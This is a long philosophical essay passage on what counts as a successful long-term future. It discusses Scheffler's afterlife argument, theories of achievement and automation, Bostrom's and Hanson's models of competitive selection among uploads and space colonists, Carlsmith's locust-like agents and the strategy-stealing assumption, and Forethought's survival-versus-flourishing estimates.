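The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed this thought in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In his second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, so any dismay must be about the absence of future people.

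Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher may be working towards treatments that are decades away. Engineers who make cities safer from earthquakes, campaigners who reform institutions and scholars who add to a tradition all rely on somebody coming later. He suspects that even quieter pleasures, such as reading, might lose some of their appeal. People know that they will die, but they still find their activities worthwhile. Scheffler concludes that in some ways, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

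If he is right, survival and achievement can't be scored separately, because part of the value of what people do now depends on whether others will be there to inherit it. The short-lived civilisation would have been better off not knowing about the star. If its astronomers had announced the date of the explosion fifty years ahead, much of the work done in those years might have seemed pointless to the people doing it.

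Scheffler's predictions about how people would react are conjectures, and there is good reason to doubt the most sweeping of them. Humanity will die out one day, and few people find this discouraging. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart, and audiences laugh at him. In replies published with Scheffler's lectures, Susan Wolf asks why despair should be reasonable when the end is close if it is silly when the end is far away, and Harry Frankfurt says that people value many things for their own sake, including music and friendship, and that these would keep their value.

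The argument is convincing for activities whose point lies in later results, such as cancer research, but not for a string quartet played for friends tonight. It also supports only the survival of people who can continue the work. If a cancer researcher's successors were subsistence farmers who could not read her papers, her work would come to nothing, just as if she had no successors.

Even so, the argument broadens the case against extinction. Greaves mentions Scheffler among philosophers who might consider premature extinction enormously bad without relying on the total view. Scheffler's reasons start from what living people care about, so people who reject impersonal value can also accept them.

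### What makes something an achievement

According to Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently brings about a product. Getting dressed doesn't qualify for most adults because it is too easy. Winning the lottery, though unlikely, doesn't qualify either, because the winner doesn't competently cause the win. The product may be separate from the process, such as a cured patient, or it may be the activity itself, such as a dance.

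Philosophers disagree about what makes a process difficult. Morgan (2026), in *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, compares several answers. Bradford's test is intense effort, while Thomas Hurka emphasises complexity and skill, and Hasko von Kriegstein a low probability of success. Morgan adds the condition that society must recognise the goal as important and valuable in its own right.

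Bradford holds that achievements are valuable because they exercise capacities that make us good as human beings, such as will and reason. This is also a form of perfectionism, but it is about using human abilities, whereas Parfit's version is about preserving the best things in life. On Bradford's view, an achievement can be valuable even if its product has little value. The philosopher Bernard Suits pointed out that a golfer could easily put the ball in the hole by hand. The rules of golf forbid efficient methods, which makes a trivial result hard to bring about, and people admire those who manage it.

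By this definition, the huge number of chickens is not the chickens' achievement, because they did nothing difficult to bring it about, though breeders and engineers did. The subsistence farmers do achieve a great deal. Feeding a family from poor soil through a bad winter takes skill and intense effort, probably more than most office work does. Their society cannot build on what earlier generations achieved, so each generation has to do the same hard things again. Someone who calls the society's million years a failure for lack of achievement must mean more by achievement than Bradford does, such as works that accumulate or understanding that grows.

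### When machines do everything better

Hardship threatens achievement, and abundance may too. Danaher starts from Thaddeus Metz's theory that people's lives gain meaning when they use their intellects to pursue the good, the true and the beautiful. This requires a link between what people do and what happens, and automation can cut that link. In science, for example, algorithms find patterns in data sets through steps that researchers cannot follow. People might end up healthy and rich, enjoying wonderful discoveries they had no part in making.

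Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes this further. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with leisure. In deep redundancy, much of the leisure loses its purpose too. People don't need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to shop if a machine predicts their taste better than they do. Engineered contentment could keep everyone cheerful, so the question is what else such a life could contain. Bostrom suggests rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes such as games, and purposes that come from culture and relationships. For example, a robot cannot stand in for someone whose friend wants her at his wedding.

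Danaher puts most of his hope in games. Following Hurka, he argues that a well-designed game can offer more complex challenges than practical life does, and that because its goal is worthless, all the value lies in the playing. Hurka himself thinks a life of games would be an inferior kind of flourishing because it would cut the players off from the good and the true. Danaher replies that people need to do good only because others suffer, and to seek truth only because they are ignorant, so a life of games would lack nothing once machines had dealt with both problems.

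That reply works better for the good than for the true. When nobody is ill, doctors have nothing to cure, and it would be perverse to regret that. But a machine can write out a proof without anyone understanding it. A student who works through the proof for a month gains a new understanding of her own, which she would not get from just having it on file. Only a technology that put the understanding straight into her brain would remove the need for effort.

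Yudkowsky is more suspicious of games, which he describes as synthetic work. He jokes that if people play them to collect gold and points, programmers should keep making them easier until everyone is staring at a screen displaying "YOU WIN". He concludes that people should seek goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach, and that a race is worth running only if the runner uses her own strength and could lose. He makes an exception for goals whose results matter far more than the effort, such as a cure for cancer. If aliens offered one for thirty dollars, he thinks a researcher who had spent twenty years looking for it should buy it at once.

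Bradford's definition suggests that achievement itself would survive in such a world, because a task can be difficult for a person even if it is easy for a machine. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and people still train for marathons. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess still has millions of players and admirers. These examples also suggest that society could keep recognising such goals as worthwhile, as Morgan's condition requires.

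People would no longer be needed. A doctor who saves a patient has done something difficult, and the patient is alive because of her. If a machine would step in whenever she made a mistake, she is just as skilled, but the patient would have lived anyway. People who value achievement because it exercises human abilities can regard a future of games as a success. Those who care about making a difference will find it disappointing, even if everyone in it is happy and accomplished.

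### The verdicts compared

The measured-outcome column below uses survival and numbers, the measures that writers most often propose.

| Case | Measured outcome | Impersonal good | Relative to a set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm chickens and cattle | Success | Failure if their lives are bad on balance | Success for someone who wants cheap meat, failure for someone who cares how animals live |
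| Permanent subsistence | Success by length of survival | Better than extinction on the total view, but most of the possible value is lost | Failure for those who want progress, possibly a success for those who reject technology |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Success | Worse than extinction if most lives are bad | Success for the rulers, failure for subjects who want to be free |
| Vast population with muzak and potatoes | Success | Success on the total view, failure if losing the best things outweighs numbers | Depends on whether the judge prefers more lives or richer ones |
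| Short, brilliant civilisation | Failure | Great success for a perfectionist, a small one on the total view | Success for those who wanted discovery and art, failure for those who wanted descendants |
| People who choose small families | Failure by number of descendants | Depends on how their lives go and on whether extra lives add value | Success by their own values |
| People whose machines do everything better | Success | Success if wellbeing or the use of abilities is enough | Success for those happy to play, failure for those who want to be needed |

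The first column is the easiest to fill in and the furthest from what most people would say counts as success. The other two leave much more open, because one requires choosing a theory of value and the other requires choosing who judges.

### Whether the cases only reveal their author's values

A critic could say that these cases reflect only the tastes of whoever made them up. Parfit chose the words "drab" and "muzak". If he had described a painless, endless life of quiet music and plain meals, fewer readers might have rejected it. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* argues that the intuition against the vast population comes entirely from a failure of imagination. For instance, readers may picture a medieval peasant, although the case stipulates that nobody suffers.

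People also cannot picture a trillion lives, so when they consider Parfit's case they may be reacting to one dull life and ignoring the number. Robert Nozick had objected to the total view with a "utility monster", a being that gets so much happiness from resources that the view implies everyone else should be sacrificed to it. Parfit dismissed this example because nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than ours. He thought his own case was different because we can imagine one drab life and then merely have to imagine that there are very many, but imagining so many lives is the difficult step.

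These are good reasons not to put much weight on a reaction to a single case, especially one with extreme numbers, but not to ignore the cases, because part of what they show doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. For example, chickens are extremely numerous, and many of them can hardly stand. If someone has always said that success means survival but won't call the chickens' situation a success, they have learned that survival was never their whole standard. If they do call it a success, they are consistent but still have to explain why anyone should aim for it.

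Saying that the invented cases could never happen doesn't help either. Parfit answered this with the example of someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters. That view implies that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. A believer who finds this outcome terrible can't rescue the view by pointing out that nobody can bring it about, because the view still implies that we should regret our inability.

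On the value-relative account, the critic's complaint is true but is not an objection. Cases are meant to reveal values, and readers judge them for themselves, so the values revealed are theirs as well as the author's. The complaint is more serious for someone who treats a reaction as evidence of what is good in itself. Agreement among people with very different backgrounds would partly support this use of reactions, though evolution might explain that agreement too.

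Some of these reactions are probably more widely shared than others. Few people anywhere would think it good for an animal to be too heavy to stand. Reactions to losing the best things in life may vary more, because all the examples in Parfit's series of losses, from Mozart to Verona, come from European high culture. A reader in Lagos or Kyoto might mourn different things, so perfectionists need a way to decide which losses count that doesn't just reflect their own education.

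## Whether competition preserves what people value

In Parfit's series of changes, the world gives up Mozart and Venice for larger benefits to other people. Competition could destroy such things without anyone deciding that the exchange was worth it. If one society spends a tenth of its income on music and a rival spends the same share on factories, the rival will probably grow faster. In time its habits may prevail everywhere, even if people in both societies would have preferred the music.

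How often competition preserves what people value affects how much the accounts of success differ in practice. If the traits that help a population survive and spread also make its future good, people can disagree about what success means and still rank most futures in the same order. Otherwise, a future could rank highest on survival, population and power but have no value by any other standard.

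Past progress is weaker evidence of future progress than it looks. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom uses the name "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution will keep moving in a good direction because it has done so until now. Evolution produced consciousness, language and reason, and human societies have lately added longer lives and more knowledge. But if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining 0.1% would all still look back on a long run of progress, just as we do. And even if progress was almost inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may not last.

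### Minds that give up whatever slows them down

Bostrom's economy of specialised modules, with no conscious beings in it, is the more extreme of his two examples. In the other, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but have lost humour, love, games, art and friendship. The fittest minds are those that work nonstop, perhaps to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

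People can afford leisure today because economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Most couples have fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up, but neither limit would apply to uploads. If an upload and all its copies each made one new copy a week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could keep up, so income per upload would fall until it barely covered the cost of running one. An upload that took time off to play might then earn too little to keep running.

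Bostrom concludes that preventing such ruthlessly efficient minds from arising would require a static society in which nobody may experiment. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, and new combinations of modules could behave in ways nobody predicted. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

He prefers to change what succeeds, which a government could do by taxing outsourcing and subsidising "eudaemonic" agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and hobbies. He doubts that a free market would protect them unaided, because more productive rivals might steal from them or their own values might drift. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and so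 spends the money on something else.

A single country could not do this for long. If it taxed its most efficient workers, it would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would continue between countries instead of within them. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

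### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) explains why competition in space could be fiercest at the frontier, even though there is so much room. Hanson modelled a wave of interstellar colonisation to work out what it would look like to astronomers. In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights there.

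The number of surviving seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the amount of resources it has for launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The leading edge moves at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or more, since a lineage with a smaller G would die out.

At that speed, G is exactly 1. If frontier colonies could each deliver two surviving seeds, some could give up one to travel faster, and the others would fall behind the frontier. Each colony therefore expects only one seed to survive, even if it launches a thousand. This makes tougher seeds enormously valuable. If the risk of destruction is constant along the route, a trillion ordinary seeds would yield as many survivors as a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are twice as tough again.

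Over many generations, this process selects for colonists who care mainly about staying at the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling. Most of the colonised region eventually lies far behind the frontier. The few colonists left there share their ancestors' preferences, so they try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. This expansion counts as a success if success is measured by territory, even though few colonists remain to benefit from most of it.

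Hanson's model is less bleak than the image of a fire suggests, because colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that take too long to exploit. He allows that slower waves with quite different preferences might come later and use them. A wave from the same starting point at 79% of the leader's speed would reach about half the leader's volume by any given date, because volume is proportional to the cube of distance and 0.79³ is about 0.49. These later settlers could live well on the resources left behind, if the first colonists did not return to stop them.

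Selection also needs many generations to work. If each seed travels 10 light years, a lineage needs 100 million generations to cross a billion light years, but if seeds fly directly to distant galaxies, it might need only a few. *Space races*, a study of how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts long-range colonisation with Hanson's model in this way and suggests that it might favour different strategies.

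### Races that nobody wants, and locusts

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made "Moloch" a popular name for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about. Beren's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) applies the idea to a world of many competing AIs. In the July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith argues that Alexander's essay fails to separate two problems with different solutions.

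Some competition leaves every competitor worse off than cooperation would. Suppose that two civilisations can each claim 50 galaxies. If they race, each burns 40 as fuel and has 10 left. If they both go slowly, each burns 5 and keeps 45. Both prefer the second result, so the difficulty is making and enforcing an agreement. Arms races often have this structure. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because everyone wants a solution and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

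In other cases, good values lose even though no better bargain is available. A person's ability to work is distinct from the values that direct the work. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects machines to become better than humans at almost all work, but human values could still compete if some machines pursued them as effectively as rival machines pursued other goals.

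The strategy-stealing assumption is the hope that humans could gain influence as effectively as AIs with the same resources. It is named after a type of proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and win instead. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with a world in which AIs with bad goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs, by symmetry each should finish with an equal share, and humanity should keep 99% in expectation. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

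The argument works well against a rival that wants resources for some later purpose. A utilitarian and an agent that wants only paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they later use them. But Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A utilitarian who copied them would destroy the galaxies she wanted to fill with happy people.

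Carlsmith argues that agreement doesn't help either, because the locusts already have what they want. This is strictly true only of locusts that value the race, or the weapons, for their own sake. Locusts that wanted as much growth as possible over the whole future might accept a treaty on borders, since wars destroy things they could have consumed. But such a treaty would still let them consume everything on their own side of the border.

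Carlsmith cites the burning of the cosmic commons as a race that all the parties would rather avoid. That describes the early part of Hanson's model better than the later part. After enough generations, selection has changed what the colonists want, and they no longer prefer the slower pace their ancestors would have liked. Any agreement to slow down has to come before this happens. In a later, less technical account of the model, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era".

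Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals have no such rules.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which good agents count as a cost in itself.
- Good agents may have to protect vulnerable beings, such as biological humans.
- Rivals that don't mind if their descendants have different values can save the expense of preventing this.
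- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people to adopt.
- Agents that reflect less or take more risks may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

A reader who replied to the talk added the danger of vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could start it, everyone else could not defend themselves by copying that group's strategy and would have to police all of settled space.

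These failures do not all favour bad values. A cruel agent may also have rules it refuses to break, or fragile dependants to protect. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to search every possible set of values for one that would beat his own, since it would be astonishing if the assumption held against all of them. Competitiveness also has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The important question is whether likely competitors will have an advantage. The cases involving honesty, caution and the protection of the weak are hard to dismiss because real competitors already differ in these respects.

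### How a small disadvantage grows

Suppose two groups start out equal, and each period the faster one grows by 1% more than the slower, perhaps because the slower one spends a little on things that do not help it grow. After *n* periods, the slower group's share of the total is 1 / (1 + 1.01<sup>n</sup>).

| Periods | Size of the faster group relative to the slower | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|
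| 10 | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 50 | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 500 | 145 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times | 0.005% |

A head start only delays the slower group's decline. If it begins with 99% of the total, as the humans do in Christiano's example, the faster group catches up after 462 periods. After 1,000 periods the slower group has less than 0.5%.

The slower group may still have grown. If it grew by 2% each period, it would be about 400 million times its original size when its share fell to 0.005%. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this way from losing one's resources and dying out. He considers even the milder kind a disaster, because the faster group uses up space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who only wanted their own community to thrive might be satisfied. Hanson (2021) points out in *On Evolved Values* that people may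 decide not to play to win the evolutionary game, but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

The result depends heavily on how long the competition lasts. If all available resources have owners after 50 periods, and nobody can take them by force, the slower group keeps 38% for as long as it can survive. If defenders instead gained a lasting advantage after 100 periods, the slower group would keep 27%. But defence protects only what a group already has, and unclaimed territory still goes to whoever arrives first.

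Unclaimed territory in space is limited, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too quickly for any probe to reach them. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one expands 1% more slowly. The faster one makes up the 10 light years after travelling about 1,000 light years, and can then surround its rival. If the slower one is only one part in a trillion slower, because its probes carry instructions to build something worthwhile later, the faster one needs about 10 trillion light years to make up the distance. That is far more than either could ever travel, so the disadvantage hardly matters.

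This makes patience a powerful strategy. In the example with two equal groups, a group that gave up 1% of growth throughout would have 0.005% of the total after 1,000 periods. If it copied its rival and waited until then to spend, it would have half.

Patience works only under demanding conditions, though. The group must still want the same things after 1,000 periods of behaving as if it didn't. Error-correcting codes could preserve a written goal through any number of copies, but a mind that learns may change how it interprets the goal. The competition also has to end, or the group will never get to use its resources for what it values. And if the winning strategy involves burning most of a galaxy for speed, a patient group has to burn it too and will have only the remainder left.

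Estimates of how much advantage defenders will have are mostly guesswork. The reader who mentioned vacuum decay put the chance of a defensive advantage in space at about 80%, and so expected to lose only about 20% of the future's value to unrestrained locusts. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same line of argument, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed. Nobody has fought across interstellar distances, so a plan that relies on defenders being safe is a gamble even with an estimate of 80%.

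### What might survive

Some of what people value may be part of being a capable mind. If so, the assumption made so far, that competitors can do without what people value, is partly wrong. Carlsmith expects locusts to keep learning and to become as intelligent as possible, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit other intelligent beings.

Consciousness is the most important case. If any agent that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents win. If consciousness instead comes from a peculiarity of human brains, rivals could do the same work without it. Carlsmith considers the question open. It matters greatly on the impersonal-good account, because a locust world might contain trillions of minds whose lives could go well or badly, or no conscious minds.

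He is more doubtful about other valuable things. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he thinks this link is less secure. He questions the view that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, because missiles also function well and are not especially beautiful. Cooperation is often useful, but it is most useful among those who can help or harm each other, and people have not been consistently kind to the weak. But competition might keep producing new ways of life, as ecosystems do, which would at least be more interesting than a universe of identical paperclips. He compares a locust world to nature, which people have mixed feelings about.

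Bostrom considers another reason for hope, which is that future minds might keep art to advertise their abilities. Animals and people often do useless things to show off. Only a fit peacock can bear the handicap of its tail, and poetry or dancing may work in a similar way. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because many displays evolved to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also provide better evidence of its abilities than a poem, just as banks now judge wealth by financial statements more than by expensive watches. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

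Competition also gives people things they want, and someone in the audience asked Carlsmith why markets were not the better model. He answered that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Market competition therefore serves people only while they have money to spend. If the buyers are unconscious machines that want staples and paperclips, a perfectly efficient market will supply those instead.

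Hanson's model is the source of much of the pessimism about competitive futures, but he is less gloomy about them than many of his readers. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads who earn little more than it costs to run them and spend most of their time working. But uploads need not feel hunger, illness or exhaustion, and selection would favour those who enjoyed their jobs. Hanson thinks such lives could be well worth living. On the total view, an enormous population living this way might be a great success. A perfectionist, or anyone who thinks leisure and freedom are central to a good life, could accept Hanson's description of this future and still find it bleak.

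Hanson's picture differs from All-Work-And-No-Fun mainly in how the workers feel. Competition determines how much they work, but it doesn't clearly determine how they feel, because fear can motivate a worker as well as enjoyment can. We can count on selection to favor the better version, with happy workers, only if they are reliably more productive than frightened ones. If they are, even a small advantage would have a large effect after 1,000 periods.

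### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that future is good or bad.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers usually had enough people to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that nobody chose it, so it was not a mistake.

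This example also complicates the case against competition, because the verdict depends on whose values are used, as it did for the America of 2000. For people who wanted to keep foraging, the change was a disaster that lasted thousands of years. But it eventually led to cities, medicine and literature, which most people living now would not give up.

People in rich countries may underestimate the force of competition because they have so much freedom to ignore it. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power even where cheaper and cleaner energy would probably strengthen their economies. Assadi gives two reasons to doubt that this freedom will last. First, incomes cannot grow forever from fixed resources, so population growth may eventually return people to subsistence. Second, technology now changes before competition can eliminate less efficient habits and institutions, but if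 progress slows, competition will have time to eliminate them.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to become universal. Failing that, separate powers could coordinate. For example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit licences and rotate fishing spots, and they policed the system themselves. If neither was possible, each group could still live as it liked if defenders had a strong advantage. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this kind of protection from farmers before ships could reach them.

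Technology might help rival powers coordinate. They could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke a treaty, or they could jointly build machines to enforce one. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection that looked legitimate to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning entry could make an object with very little fissile material register as a warhead, which would let a country claim to have dismantled weapons it still had.

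If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination | no world government) × P(no defensive advantage | neither of these).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of each safeguard failing if the earlier ones fail are 50%, 60% and 50%. The minimum probability of an evolutionary future is then 15%. To get below 1%, someone would have to be quite confident in all three safeguards. For example, the minimum would be 0.8% if each had an 80% chance of working when the earlier ones failed. The true probability may be higher, because each safeguard only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government, for example, might see the danger and do nothing. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as extinction, ends the competition first.

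### The cost of control

Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could let an oppressive regime become global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might be unusually stable. A tyranny with neighbours has to keep up with their technology, and its subjects can see that other people live better. A world tyranny could let science and the economy stagnate and follow the rule "Avoid all change".

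Control could also fail without a tyrant. A government with no competitors might slowly decay, as monopolies often do, and Assadi cites Hanson's concern that world government would "rot". If it collapsed after a million years, competition would resume and could shape almost all the remaining time. Yet measures to prevent collapse, such as surveillance and strict limits on new ideas, could easily make life under the government worse.

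Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal structure. It could permit many ways of life, including useful machines with no inner life, and restrict only those that threatened to crowd out eudaemonic agents. It could even allow risky experiments, because it would keep the power to intervene if they went badly. This design is attractive, but the power to intervene at any time would also make a bad government very hard to remove.

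Carlsmith compares preventing the rise of dangerous competitors to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. But he thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from agents with locust-like values. A ban on creating such agents would interfere with far fewer people than general control over growth and technology. The ban would be hard to define, though, because these agents could emerge gradually. Firms and states already seek growth for its own sake to some degree, and competition may reward each small step toward locust-like values.

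Whether restraining competition is worth the risk of tyranny depends partly on how good the competitive future would be. Suppose that the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and that an attempt to restrain competition has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 60 and a 20% chance of leading to a tyranny worth −50. The attempt's expected value is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38. That is better than unrestrained competition if competition would produce an unconscious economy worth 0, but worse if it would produce a world of busy, contented uploads worth 45. Bostrom and Hanson could agree on every probability and still choose differently, because they disagree about how much the uploads' lives are worth.

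## How much of the best possible outcome a surviving future would reach

Deciding whether to restrain competition required scoring the possible futures. A world of busy, contented uploads, for example, scored 45 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. In *Better Futures*, an essay series that Forethought published in August 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and several co-authors try to work out what such scores mean and how high a surviving future is likely to score. They argue that humanity could survive, grow rich and make nearly everyone happy, and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved.

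### Surviving and flourishing

The series treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's example sets S at 80% and F at 10%. Removing every risk to survival would then add (1 − S) × F, or 2 percentage points, while reaching the best feasible future if humanity survives would add S × (1 − F), or 72 points. By this measure, failing to flourish is 36 times as big a problem as failing to survive, and raising F from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

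These inputs are illustrative, although MacAskill says they are close to his own views. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with Phil Trammell, gives a range that they both find reasonable. The table shows this range along with the example above.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk to survival | Gain from reaching the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
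| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever S is larger than F. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, objected in a comment on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that the danger from AI is much greater than these values of S imply. He may be right, but if F is 10%, flourishing is still nine times the bigger problem even with a 50% chance of survival. The estimate of F therefore matters more than the estimate of S, though it is much harder to make.

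The two numbers may also be linked. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If someone's work prevented a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, so the expected F of the future they saved is only 1.9%. A reader called Larks replied that competition may cause both danger and progress, in which case the worlds at greatest risk could also be among the most promising. MacAskill agreed that competition has often benefited people, but doubted that it would still do so once every society had reached the limits of science and wealth.

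### What the scale measures

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be worth, say, 10% of another. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, so it is better than an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A near-best future, or "eutopia", is worth at least 0.9.

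Both ends of this scale depend on earlier judgments. The top is the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it depends on what the forecaster believes is possible. The bottom is extinction with no morally valuable successor, so the forecaster must first decide which successors are valuable. If machines replaced humanity and lived well, people who value only human lives would consider the outcome worthless, while people who also value machine lives would not.

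MacAskill and Trammell also think it more likely than not that other animals would eventually produce a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species might therefore count as "surviving" in their model, though most people would not use the word that way.

The gambles also measure two attitudes at once. Someone may prefer a pleasant world to a gamble on the best one because she thinks the best is only slightly better, or because she is very averse to risking extinction. Either attitude gives the pleasant world a high score.

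### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are very happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join whichever cultures suit them. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

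Most people would rather have this society for certain than a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, which implies that they value it at more than 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill feel the pull of that judgment but reject it, because the description leaves room for serious flaws that the inhabitants might never notice:

- Digital beings might be property. They need not suffer for this to matter, since they could simply be much worse off than they might have been. If they had votes instead, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
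- People might pursue the wrong kind of wellbeing. They could fill the future with blissful machines that learn and achieve nothing, or with rich, effortful lives when only bliss matters.
- The law might forbid the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.
- Whoever reached other star systems first might keep them, leaving almost everything in the hands of those most eager to grab it.
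- Lives might be too similar to one another, or too unequal.

The society might also be far too small, if the total view in population ethics is correct.

Few of these questions have an answer that every moral view would accept, because what one view treats as a flaw another treats as an improvement. Some environmentalists would be pleased with a universe kept as a nature reserve, but people who want it full of flourishing lives would think nearly all of it wasted. On the impersonal-good account, one list of flaws is correct, though the inhabitants may not know which. Each set of values has its own list on the value-relative account, so the score given to common-sense utopia depends on which values are used.

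Moorhouse and MacAskill add that societies normally have serious moral failings that many of their members don't notice. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, which many of them took for granted. People with very different values also regard the present as a catastrophe, whether because of factory farming, abortion, inequality or the loss of faith. This is good evidence that societies usually fall far short by any one set of values. But the shortfall might be smaller in a richer and freer future, since hunger and preventable disease account for much of today's.

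They also suspect that people underestimate how far away a great future is. Someone who thinks "my life would be almost perfect if only I had X" usually wants something else after getting X, and a civilisation might do the same. But this habit is weak evidence about value, because people who always find new faults would find them even in a future that is close to the best.

### Multiplying the factors

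Forethought uses a toy model to show how a few flaws could greatly reduce the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value is 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of only 0.03, even though its average score is 0.73.

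Strictly, these values must be divided by the value of the best feasible future, which is the 99.99th percentile, or about 0.64 in the model. The mean future then scores about 5% of the best, and about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great.

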